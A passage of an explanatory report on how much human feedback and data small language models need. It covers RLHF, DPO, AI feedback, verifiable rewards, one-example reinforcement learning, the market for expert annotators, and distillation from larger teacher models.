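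### The small model that people preferred

Ouyang's team trained InstructGPT models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and tested them on prompts from customers whose requests were not in the training data. Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had the same design. The result held when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, ranked the models similarly.

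Human feedback gave the small model its advantage, but only over a large model that had received none. When the 175-billion-parameter model also received feedback, as InstructGPT, people preferred it to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with worked examples 71% of the time. Feedback also added little to the small model's knowledge of the world. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, though the larger InstructGPT models did better than GPT-3 models of their size.

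The result also applies more to general assistants than to narrow tasks. About 46% of the customers' prompts asked for writing and 11% for ideas, while 3.5% asked for classification and 1.9% for extracting information from a text. OpenAI also fine-tuned copies of the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. So some 46,000 prompts with human feedback made a better assistant than a million task examples did. The public collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' prompts. A developer who wants a model for just one of those tasks has much less need for people's opinions of its answers.

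### Which human input each method removes

RLHF uses people in several ways, and later methods cut different parts of their work.

| Method | What people no longer provide | What people still provide |
|---|---|---|
| Careful selection | Comparisons, and most demonstrations | About 1,000 chosen or written answers |
| Direct preference optimisation | Nothing | Demonstrations and comparisons |
| AI feedback | Some or all comparisons | Written principles, prompts |
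| Verifiable reward | Demonstrations and comparisons | Problems with known answers, or a checking program |

*LIMA* (2023) is the best-known argument for choosing training examples carefully. Meta researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 prompts with good answers, without human comparisons of answers or a reward model. They took most of the examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote 250 themselves. When people compared answers to 300 new prompts, they rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. In trials with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, doubling the number of examples did not improve the model's answers, but using more varied prompts and better-written example answers did.

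The Meta team acknowledged that such examples take a lot of mental effort to create, which makes the method hard to scale. LIMA was also less reliable than commercial models, and an unlucky or hostile prompt could produce a weak answer. Two months later, Meta released Llama 2's chat models, which it had trained with more than a million human annotations, so it evidently didn't think a thousand examples were enough for a product.

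*ALMA* (2024) also cuts the work of collecting prompts. The researchers repeatedly showed a base model three to five prompts from a set of 5,000 and had the model write another in the same style, producing 100 million different prompts. Because a random sample would have contained mostly common requests, they sorted the prompts into a million groups by similarity and, in each round of training, took one prompt from each of about 50,000 groups. People supplied 5,000 demonstrations, plus 4,000 judgments to train an automatic judge. That is a fifth as many labelled items as InstructGPT used and far fewer than the million behind Llama 2.

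### Comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes less computation and engineering than RLHF. It needs the same comparisons, though it is sometimes described as needing less feedback.

The method rests on a fact about the objective above. The best possible model for that objective gives each answer its original probability P₀ multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

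r = β × log(P / P₀) + c

where c is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Predicting a preference takes only the difference between two rewards, so c cancels out. A developer can therefore treat the model's own probabilities as the reward and train it directly on the comparisons, with no second network and no trial and error:

loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log(P_w / P₀_w) − log(P_l / P₀_l)))) ]

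Here w is the answer the person preferred and l the one they rejected. Suppose β is 1. Before training, P equals P₀ for both answers, so the predicted chance that the person prefers w to l is 50%. If training doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, the predicted chance rises to 80%.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, a related method, slightly reduces the human work. According to *InstructionCP* (2024), it needs only a judgement of whether a single answer is desirable, so people don't have to compare two answers.

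All of these methods can use comparisons made by either people or models. The Olmo 3 team, for instance, saved human work by taking most of its comparisons from other models, and DPO contributed little to that saving.

### Feedback written by a model

In December 2022, researchers at Anthropic described Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers according to written principles. First, the model answers a provocative prompt, criticises its answer under a principle such as avoiding harmful advice, and rewrites it. The researchers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. Then a model reads a principle and two answers and chooses the answer that fits the principle better. The researchers train a reward model on these choices, and the rest works like RLHF.

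Anthropic's principles replaced human judgments about harm, which are unpleasant work for contractors, but not human judgments about helpfulness. Anthropic trained its reward model on about 183,000 harmlessness comparisons made by a model and about 135,000 helpfulness comparisons made by people.

In 2023, Google researchers led by Harrison Lee tried replacing all the human comparisons with ones made by a large language model, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They trained one model to summarise text using human comparisons and another using the AI comparisons. People preferred the first model's summaries to those of an ordinary fine-tuned model 73% of the time, and the second's 71% of the time, too small a difference to show that either was better. Summarising has no single correct answer, which makes this a harder test of AI feedback than classification would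 be.

The large model that made Google's comparisons had itself learned from human raters, though, so a developer who uses such a model as a judge still benefits from their work without hiring any raters. AI feedback reduces the human work needed for each new model because one judge can help train many models.

### Letting a program grade the answers

When a program can check a model's answers, training can proceed without human judgments of them. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1-Zero, which it trained from the base version of DeepSeek-V3 without any demonstrations or comparisons. The model attempted problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and a program rewarded it for correct final answers, for code that passed tests, and for writing its reasoning and answer in the required places. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, rose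 from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training, it also began to write longer solutions and check its own work without being shown how.

People still supplied the problems and the correct answers. But one answer can be used to grade millions of attempts, and school and contest mathematics problems already have answers.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. To make R1, the version for the public, DeepSeek first trained on several thousand readable worked solutions. At the end, it added a reward model for helpfulness and safety, which brought back some human feedback because R1 had to talk to people. That last stage is of little use for a narrow task whose output is a category, a tool choice or a proof. The tool-selection models and the Goedel prover in the previous section learned from automatic checks much as R1 did, with 8 billion parameters instead of 671 billion.

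### Training on a single problem

If the checking takes no human effort, the remaining human input is the set of problems, and several teams tried to shrink that set in 2025. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced it to one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, and their main test was MATH500, a set of 500 contest problems.

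They trained the model on 1,209 problems for 500 steps and ranked the problems by how much the model's success rate on each varied during that run. Then they went back to the original model and trained it on a single problem, copied 128 times to fill a training batch. The model made eight attempts at each copy, or 1,024 attempts a step, and each attempt earned a reward of 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise.

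| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

The best single training problem was about a circle through three given points. Another effective one asked for the speed of wind on a sail. The base model could almost solve it before training, and answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 58% of 128 attempts, which is correct to one decimal place. The answer key had 12.8, so the model improved even though it was learning from a slightly wrong answer.

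Training on any one of the 14 problems that Wang and colleagues tried raised the model's MATH500 score, and 12 of them raised it by at least 28 points. The other two had a wrong answer in the key or were too hard for the model, so it almost never earned a reward, but they still raised the score by 18 and 9 points. The model usually learned to solve its one problem within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps afterwards. By the end, its attempts at the training problem contained gibberish in several languages, but its answers to test problems were still readable.

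The saving is real but easy to exaggerate. Training for two thousand steps on one problem takes about two million attempts, each graded by a program, and the team notes that its method may take more computation than training on the full set. Using the team's ranking to pick a problem also requires training on all 1,209 first. The team reported the best of many saved versions of each model, which inflates the scores in every row that involved training.

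### Was the ability already there?

Wang's team concluded that the ability to reason was "already buried in the base model", since a single problem could hardly teach it any mathematics. In their view, training on that problem only made the model use what it had learned in pretraining.

The team's own checks show that much of what the model learned was how to finish an answer properly. Before training, it put its final answer in the required box in only 60% of its answers to MATH500, and it often repeated itself until it ran out of space. Training on the sail problem with a reward for any readable final answer, right or wrong, raised its score from 36.0% to 65.4%. Rewarding only correct answers to the same problem raised it to 72.8%, so about four fifths of the gain came from learning to finish. Training for 20 steps with no reward, only a term that encourages varied output, raised the score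 to 63.4%.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained far less. Meta had fine-tuned it as an assistant, and it already finished its answers properly and rarely repeated itself. Training on one problem raised its score from 40.8% to 45.8%, and training on all 1,209 raised it to 43.2%. With a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, including the sail problem and a solution in the prompt raised the score from 51.0% to 75.4%, while training on one problem raised it to 79.2%. The team did not test models larger than 7 billion parameters or tasks such as programming.

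Two other studies from early 2025 trained on about a thousand examples, using demonstrations instead of rewards. For s1, a team led by Niklas Muennighoff at Stanford collected about 59,000 questions and kept 1,000 hard ones from many different fields, each with a long chain of reasoning taken from one of Google's Gemini models. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model then solved 50% of the 2024 AIME problems, or 57% when the team made it reason longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped. OpenAI's o1-preview had solved 45%. Training on a random 1,000 questions from the same pool gave 37%, and training on all 59,000 gave 53%. The contest has only 30 problems, so the model trained on the selected questions solved four more than the one trained on the random set and one fewer than the one trained on the full pool.

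LIMO, from researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, trained the same Qwen model on 817 hand-picked problems with detailed solutions. The resulting model solved 57% of the AIME problems and 95% of MATH500. Fine-tuning that Qwen model on more than 100,000 ordinary solutions from a public collection had instead lowered its AIME score to 6.5%. An earlier Qwen model of the same size, trained on the same 817 problems, solved only about a tenth of the AIME problems, so the difference came from what the newer model had learned in pretraining and earlier fine-tuning. This supports Wang's reading more directly than the one-problem experiment does.

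In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues reported a limit to what such training adds. They let models make many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained with verifiable rewards solved more problems than base models when each had one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. A base model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 100. Reinforcement learning can raise that 5% to 60%, which is very useful to someone who wants one good answer, without enabling the model to solve any new problems.

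Researchers at Nvidia disputed this a month later. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, on about 136,000 problems in five areas. The trained model solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest on logic puzzles that the original model had rarely seen. Both findings may be right. Where pretraining has covered a subject thoroughly, as with school mathematics, training on a handful of problems can bring out most of the model's ability, while an unfamiliar task needs many problems and a long training run.

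Leaked test questions also make the Qwen results harder to interpret. In July 2025, Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 question, and it wrote out the rest exactly for more than half of them. Llama 3.1 did so for fewer than 4%. The Qwen model could complete none of a set of questions published after Qwen2.5's release, and only accurate rewards improved its score on them. So some of the "buried" ability in Wang's experiment may have been memory of the test. Leakage is less of a concern for the s1 and LIMO results because the 2024 AIME is newer, although it was already public when the Qwen team released Qwen2.5.

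The models in the one-problem, s1 and LIMO experiments learned from at most a thousand problems, but they had already been pretrained on trillions of tokens. Only Wang's models were small; the s1 and LIMO models had 32 billion parameters and learned at least some of their reasoning from larger models.

### Why spending on human experts has grown

The business of paying people to teach models has grown quickly, even if a model can learn mathematics from one problem and an answer key. *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025), an investigation for The Verge, found no good statistics, but investors and people in the industry estimated that AI companies would spend over $10 billion on training data in 2025. About five companies accounted for the vast majority of it.

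Mercor, which recruits professionals to train and test AI models, is the clearest example. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, it took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that came from companies that build general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that Mercor's annualized revenue doubled in four months to $2 billion, and that contractors receive 60% to 70% of what customers pay. At that share, Mercor paid contractors roughly $370 million to $430 million in the first half of 2026. In November 2026, its chief executive announced another $750 million of investment at a $20 billion valuation.

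Mercor's competitors are growing too. *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (Hornstein and Weinberg) reports that Handshake's revenue from AI training rose from $550 million to nearly $1 billion a year.

These sums don't measure the amount of feedback directly, because the hourly price has risen. Surge AI, another supplier, was known for paying well when it paid raters about $30 an hour. By October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers $400, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Some of the money also pays for tests that show developers where a model is weak but don't train it. But price increases alone could explain a doubling of revenue in four months only if they had been very fast.

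Demand for the older, cheaper kind of work has fallen at some suppliers. Appen, an Australian company that earned 80% of its revenue from five technology companies, was worth $4.3 billion in August 2020 and less than $130 million by the end of 2025.

### What the experts now produce

Verifiable rewards work where success is easy to check, but few professional tasks have an answer key. For example, no program can determine whether a legal brief is good. Expert ratings help, but models easily learn to sound expert or flatter the user without becoming more accurate.

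AI companies therefore pay professionals to write *grading rubrics*, lists of specific criteria for a good answer to one prompt. *Feeding the machine* gives an example from a medical test that OpenAI published. The prompt concerns an unresponsive neighbour, and a model earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. If all 19 counted equally, an answer that met 14 would score 74%. Another language model can check each criterion, so an expert only has to write the rubric once for it to be used on any number of answers. Open-ended work can then be graded much like a mathematics problem with an answer key, although the rubric reflects one expert's view of what matters.

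People who write rubrics told The Verge that it is not unusual to spend ten hours or more on one. Suppliers said that AI companies order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run. At ten hours each, 50,000 rubrics would take 250 people working full time for a year, compared with the 40 contractors who supplied all of InstructGPT's feedback. Suppliers have an interest in making demand look strong, and the average rubric may take less than ten hours. Even a tenth of that estimate would still be a large project.

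Professionals also help build *practice environments*, simplified copies of software in which a model can learn by trial and error. One might imitate a food-delivery site or a sales database, with a rubric for scoring whether the model found the right record, changed the right field and sent the right message. Mercor bought Deeptune, a company that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose. Building an environment takes people's time, but a model can then practise in it as often as its developer likes.

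### Feedback per task and feedback in total

Developers need very few human ratings or comparisons, and often none, to train a model on a narrow task with a checkable answer. This was already true at the start of 2025, when R1-Zero appeared, and largely true before that for ordinary classification, where fine-tuning on labelled examples had never required anyone to rate a model's output. The training does require correct answers. Despite the one-problem result, a bank training a message sorter would still need the few hundred to few thousand labelled examples typical of the fine-tuning experiments in the previous section, though a larger model can write many of those labels.

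The need for human feedback has fallen less for open-ended tasks. A model can make many of the comparisons that people would otherwise make, and developers can reuse a rubric, but an expert still has to decide what a good diagnosis or contract looks like.

In total, the industry buys more human feedback than ever, or at least pays far more for it. The total can grow even as each task needs less feedback. If new methods cut the human work per task to a tenth while developers train models on a hundred times as many tasks, the total rises tenfold. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), Mercor's announcement of its new funding, counts more than 800 occupations in the United States alone, each with tasks on which nobody has yet tested a model. Mercor sells the service that would fill this gap, but customers' spending so far also suggests that demand is growing.

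Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, sees AI companies' spending on human data as evidence about how well models generalise. He told The Verge that if the companies were right about where the technology was going, their need for human data would fall as models improved, until no human was needed. Instead, they were buying data for ever more specific uses. But a company may buy data to improve a product this year, even if a later model could do without it.

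Most of this money pays for training the largest models, and developers of small models usually spend much less. Mercor has begun selling to companies that train an open model for their own work. Foody argues that these companies need two kinds of knowledge that no model has by default, which are how professionals do a task and how the particular company wants it done. A small model can get much of the first kind from a larger model. The second has to come from the company's own staff or records, and someone has to check that the finished model has learned it.

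## Do small models depend on the large models they match?

Many of the small models in the previous sections learned from a larger one. GPT-5.4 labelled the examples for Preply's grammar model, GPT-3.5 wrote phi-1's textbooks, and Meta's Maverick, with 402 billion parameters, wrote worked solutions for the tool-selection models. Researchers call this *distillation*, and the large model the *teacher* and the small one the *student*. Distillation makes it harder to judge how much data and feedback the small models save, because some of what the student did without went into training the teacher.

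### Copying the teacher's probabilities

An older form of distillation uses the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a program that recognises a picture of a BMW. The program gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than the probability of "carrot". A plain label doesn't show which things resemble each other.

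These probabilities are often so close to zero that they barely affect training. Hinton and his co-authors enlarge them with a setting called *temperature*, T. A network computes a raw score z for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities:

q_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

The temperature T is normally 1. Suppose a bank's teacher model scores a message 6 for "card complaint", 4 for "card question" and 0 for "mortgage". At T = 1 the probabilities are 87.9%, 11.9% and 0.2%. At T = 4 they are 55%, 33% and 12%, which gives the student a much clearer signal about all three categories.

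The student then trains on a weighted sum of two losses:

loss = (1 − w) × (−log q_y) + w × T² × (−Σ_i p_i × log q_i)

In the left-hand term, q_y is the student's probability for the correct answer at T = 1. In the right-hand term, p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities at the higher temperature, and the term is smallest when they agree. The factor T² compensates for the high temperature, which weakens this term's effect on the parameters. Hinton's team usually got the best results with most of the weight on the teacher's probabilities. A developer with no correct answers to train on can drop the left-hand term.

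In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they adjusted a single parameter that made it too reluctant to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. They chose the adjustment using the test itself, which inflates the result, but the smaller network had still learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

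For a language model, the possible answers are tokens, so the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities at each position in a text. A developer can do this with its own models or open ones, but companies that sell access to closed models typically don't reveal the full probabilities.

### Training on text the teacher wrote

The other form needs only the teacher's text. The teacher answers a set of prompts, and the student fine-tunes on the answers as if people had written them.

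Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, had the teacher explain its answers as well. They gave Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM about ten worked examples per task, and it wrote a label and a short explanation for each training input. The students were T5 models with 220 million to 11 billion parameters. Each learned to produce the label when the input began with one marker and the explanation when it began with another:

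loss = label loss + λ × explanation loss

λ (lambda) sets the weight of the explanations. In use, the student writes only the label, so the explanations add no running cost.

On ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, a 770-million-parameter student beat the prompted PaLM using 80% of the human-labelled examples. The same T5 model with ordinary fine-tuning fell short of PaLM even with all of them. Across four tasks, a 220-million-parameter student needed 20% to 87.5% fewer labelled examples to beat ordinary fine-tuning on the full set. The students also beat a version of PaLM with a small trained model on top of its outputs, although Hsieh and colleagues note that other ways of tuning PaLM might do better.

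The teacher model didn't always have to be very large. On ANLI, the 220-million-parameter student scored 43.6 with ordinary fine-tuning. PaLM's explanations raised the score to 49.6, and explanations from a 20-billion-parameter model raised it to 48.2, about three quarters of PaLM's gain. But on arithmetic word problems, the smaller teacher's explanations added only 0.4 points, while PaLM's added 2.9.

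A student model trained only on the teacher's text isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes a newer method in which the student writes the text and the teacher guides it, for example by providing the teacher's probabilities for each token. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares this method with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model. The distilled model solved 74.4% of the 2024 AIME problems, while the one trained with reinforcement learning solved 67.6%. Distillation took about a tenth as much processor time.

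### Style without ability

In 2023, several teams fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly conversations that users had posted online. Paid raters, who did not know which model wrote each answer, judged about 70% of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

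The imitation models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model did so 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But on Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, imitation made the models worse unless the training data resembled the test.

| | No imitation | ChatGPT conversations | ChatGPT answers to similar questions |
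|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. For the last column, Gudibande and colleagues took ten questions with answers from the Natural Questions validation set and had ChatGPT produce 6,000 more. Training on these examples closed almost two thirds of the larger model's gap with ChatGPT, so even this sceptical study found that distillation works for one narrow task. They concluded that a better base model improved general ability far more than additional imitation data did.

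### What reasoning models changed

In January 2025, DeepSeek released six models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, distilled from its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning open Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples that R1 had generated, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by three of the Qwen-based models. LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

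| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o at mathematics but did much worse on science questions and programming. The comparison is also uneven, because GPT-4o doesn't reason at length. On a set of contest problems, GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens per answer, while R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning.

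These gains went beyond style. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue's team gave models many attempts at each problem. With enough attempts, base models overtook those trained with rewards. But the 7-billion-parameter R1 student stayed well ahead of its base model however many attempts both had, so it had learned to solve problems its base model could not.

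The change since 2023 is partly due to better base models, which Gudibande and colleagues had recommended. The LLaMA models they used were pretrained on about a trillion tokens, while the Qwen2.5 models, on which most of the R1 students were based, were pretrained on about 18 trillion. The students also had much more text to imitate. If the 800,000 samples were as long as R1's average reasoning on contest problems, they came to about 7 billion tokens, nearly 50 times the largest set in the 2023 study. And a worked solution shows a method that applies to other problems, whereas a chatbot's answer to a factual question mostly shows one fact.

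Students still score below their teachers, especially when the students are very small. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, trained five students on 1.3 million prompts with reasoning and answers from the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. On open-ended mathematics, the students scored 22, 44, 55, 66 and 75 in order of size, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the teacher scored 92. On multiple-choice questions, the largest student came within about 5 points of the teacher.

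Copying the teacher's reasoning isn't always best. The reasoning was 5 to 20 times longer than the teacher's direct answers, so training on it took far more compute. With the same training compute, a larger student trained only on direct answers usually did as well as a smaller one trained on reasoning, or better. Specialisation also hurt the smallest student on general tasks, though that matters little to someone who wants only a mathematics model. After training on mathematical reasoning alone, it scored 8.2 on general open-ended questions, against 31.8 when it trained on direct answers to the same mathematics problems.

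### Small models without a teacher

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps using reinforcement learning without a teacher. It solved 47.0% of the AIME problems, compared with 72.6% for the model of the same size distilled from R1. Early attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter model produced no meaningful gain, as the models repeated themselves instead of reasoning at greater length. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) likewise found that distillation from a small number of examples could beat reinforcement learning on the same base model.

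Mistral, a French company, got a different result. *Magistral* (2025) compares three versions of its 24-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Teacher's solutions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 65.8 | 65.4 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9 | 55.6 | 62.8 |
| GPQA | 68.8 | 63.4 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 46.4 | 52.2 | 55.8 |

The model trained without a teacher did about as well overall as the one with a teacher, better on science and worse on programming. Mistral started from a model it had already fine-tuned as an assistant, while DeepSeek started from a base model, which may explain some of the disagreement between their results. Mistral's teacher also solved fewer of the AIME 2024 problems than R1 did (73.6% against 79.8%), so its student had less to gain.

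Even the Mistral model that learned only from rewards had some help from a larger model, Mistral Large 2, which helped to choose the training problems but wrote none of the training text. Mistral began with about 700,000 mathematics problems and kept 38,000. Mistral Large 2 attempted each of the original problems 16 times, and the company dropped those that were too easy or that the model never solved. A 24-billion-parameter model trained on the remaining problems then repeated the sorting on the full collection. Mistral also dropped problems where most attempts agreed on an answer that differed from the answer key, since the key was probably wrong.

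It is now hard to find a model that has learned nothing from a larger one. DeepSeek added no synthetic text to V3's pretraining data, but found that some of the web pages in it contained many answers from OpenAI's models. To rule out learning from reasoning models' text in the pretraining data, DeepSeek also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model released in August 2024, before the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. A model of the same size trained on R1's outputs, but built on a newer Qwen model, scored 55.5%.

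Clearer cases of small models succeeding without learning from larger ones come from before chatbots. ALBERT beat GPT-3 on SuperGLUE in 2020 with 32 examples per task. It learned from ordinary text, those examples and labels from models of its own size. LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 after training on ordinary web pages, books and code. Small models can therefore overtake older, larger ones without training on a larger model's outputs, but on recent reasoning tests those trained on such outputs have usually done better.

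### What the savings borrowed

A result that seems to need little data or feedback may depend on a base model already trained on trillions of tokens, or on examples that a larger model wrote, filtered or graded. The table applies this objection to six results from earlier sections.

| Result | What it seemed to need | What it borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| phi-1 beats StarCoder, 12 times its size, at Python | 7 billion tokens of text | GPT-4's ratings of code samples; about a billion tokens by GPT-3.5 |
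| Preply's 0.8-billion-parameter model beats a prompted GPT-5.6 Sol | Human annotation for the tests only | GPT-5.4's labels for about 187,000 examples |
| An 8-billion-parameter model beats Maverick at choosing tools | About 20,000 requests | Maverick's worked solutions; a base model pretrained on 36 trillion tokens |
| A 1.5-billion-parameter model doubles its MATH500 score | One problem and its answer | A mathematics model pretrained on trillions of tokens |
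| s1 beats o1-preview on the AIME | 1,000 worked solutions | Reasoning by a Gemini model; a model already fine-tuned as an assistant |
| ALBERT beats GPT-3 on SuperGLUE | 32 examples per task | Its own pretraining, but no larger model's output |

Every Qwen3 model, including the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, was pretrained on the same roughly 36 trillion tokens. For the smallest, that is about 60,000 tokens per parameter, 3,000 times Hoffmann's ratio. Qwen2.5 models generated trillions of those tokens. A company that fine-tunes a small Qwen3 model on a few thousand messages therefore benefits from both a very large text collection and an earlier generation of models.

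Generated examples can replace most of the real ones used to train a small model. In *Mobile AI Factory* (2026), a 360-million-parameter spam filter scored 0.637 out of 1 after training on 100 real messages. Adding 362 generated messages raised its score to 0.935, close to the 0.944 it reached with 4,045 mostly real ones. But the method depends on a generator that can produce good examples for the task. Only 3% of the examples generated for extracting biomedical terms passed quality control, and this was one of the two tasks where having little real data hurt the models most.

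A larger model can provide both the tasks and the grading. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey, describes the usual method for making synthetic data, in which one strong model writes examples and another scores them. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) extends this to agents, training models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on synthetic tasks in simulated environments, with rubric-based rewards. The 14-billion-parameter model matched the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 in many categories of two agent tests.

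### Who should be charged for the teacher?

Defenders of small models can reply that a teacher is trained once and can then be used for any number of students. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Generating 7 billion tokens with its 37 billion active parameters takes about 5 × 10²⁰, or 1/6,000 as many. If a thousand small models split the pretraining compute equally, each one's share would be about 1% of the compute used to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. These figures leave out R1's reinforcement learning and any solutions that DeepSeek discarded, but the conclusion would hold even if the total were much higher.

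In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) proves that distilling a trained network can take far fewer resources than learning the same task from scratch. The teacher has already done the demanding part, which is finding a rule that fits the data.

The base model and the teacher already exist, so a company with a narrow task cares mostly about what it has to add. If it needs a classifier for a language with few labelled texts, a larger model can write the training examples. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), small classifiers trained on text by Gemma or Qwen models performed within about 2% of those trained on human data. They also often beat the models that wrote their examples.

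This reply is convincing for the company, but it doesn't support the broader claim that AI development needs less data. Someone still has to train the teacher, and DeepSeek's successive models each used more text than the last. It also helps little with tasks that no existing model can do or that depend on a company's private conventions. A student that only imitates its teacher can inherit the teacher's errors, although further training can make it better than the teacher, as it did for the tool-selection model that beat Maverick.

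### Must models grow before they can shrink?

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued in 2024 that small models will depend on large ones until the training data improves. In his view, models are large because pretraining is wasteful and makes them memorise the internet. Web text mixes examples of good thinking with facts, so a model that learns from it has to absorb both. A large model can rewrite this text into a cleaner form, from which a smaller model can learn to think without memorising as much. Each model would help produce the training data for the next. He expected that eventually a model the size of GPT-2 would seem smart by the standards of 2024, though it might forget some facts about chemistry.

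The smallest model distilled from R1 has 1.5 billion parameters, the same as GPT-2. Its results fit both halves of the prediction, since it scored higher than GPT-4o on mathematics and lower on graduate-level science. But its base model was trained on a vast amount of ordinary text, so these results don't show that a model can skip memorisation.

*It's All Training* (2026) comes closer to testing that. The French company PleIAs trained models of up to 13 billion total parameters entirely on synthetic text, which it generated from selected source passages. The models trained on 10 to 140 times fewer tokens than comparable open models and performed competitively with those of similar size. They also did better than models trained on filtered web text with the same compute. But the comparison is with models of similar size, so it doesn't show that cleaner text lets a small model match a much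 larger one.

Some commercial models may already depend on larger ones in the way Karpathy describes. Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models, though neither company had confirmed it when he wrote. He also points out that synthetic data lets a developer spend more compute on each training token, because one model has to generate the token before another learns from it. Some of the compute that a small model appears to save was therefore spent generating its training data.

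The teacher has to be better than the student at the task, but not always much larger. In Hsieh's experiment, a 20-billion-parameter teacher provided most of PaLM's benefit on one task. An automatic check can sometimes replace the teacher. DeepSeek's results still support Karpathy's view, since the small models it trained by reinforcement learning alone performed well below R1's students of the same size. Mistral's success with a 24-billion-parameter model five months later suggests that whether a small model needs a teacher depends on the starting model and the training method.

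## How did the dated forecasts turn out?

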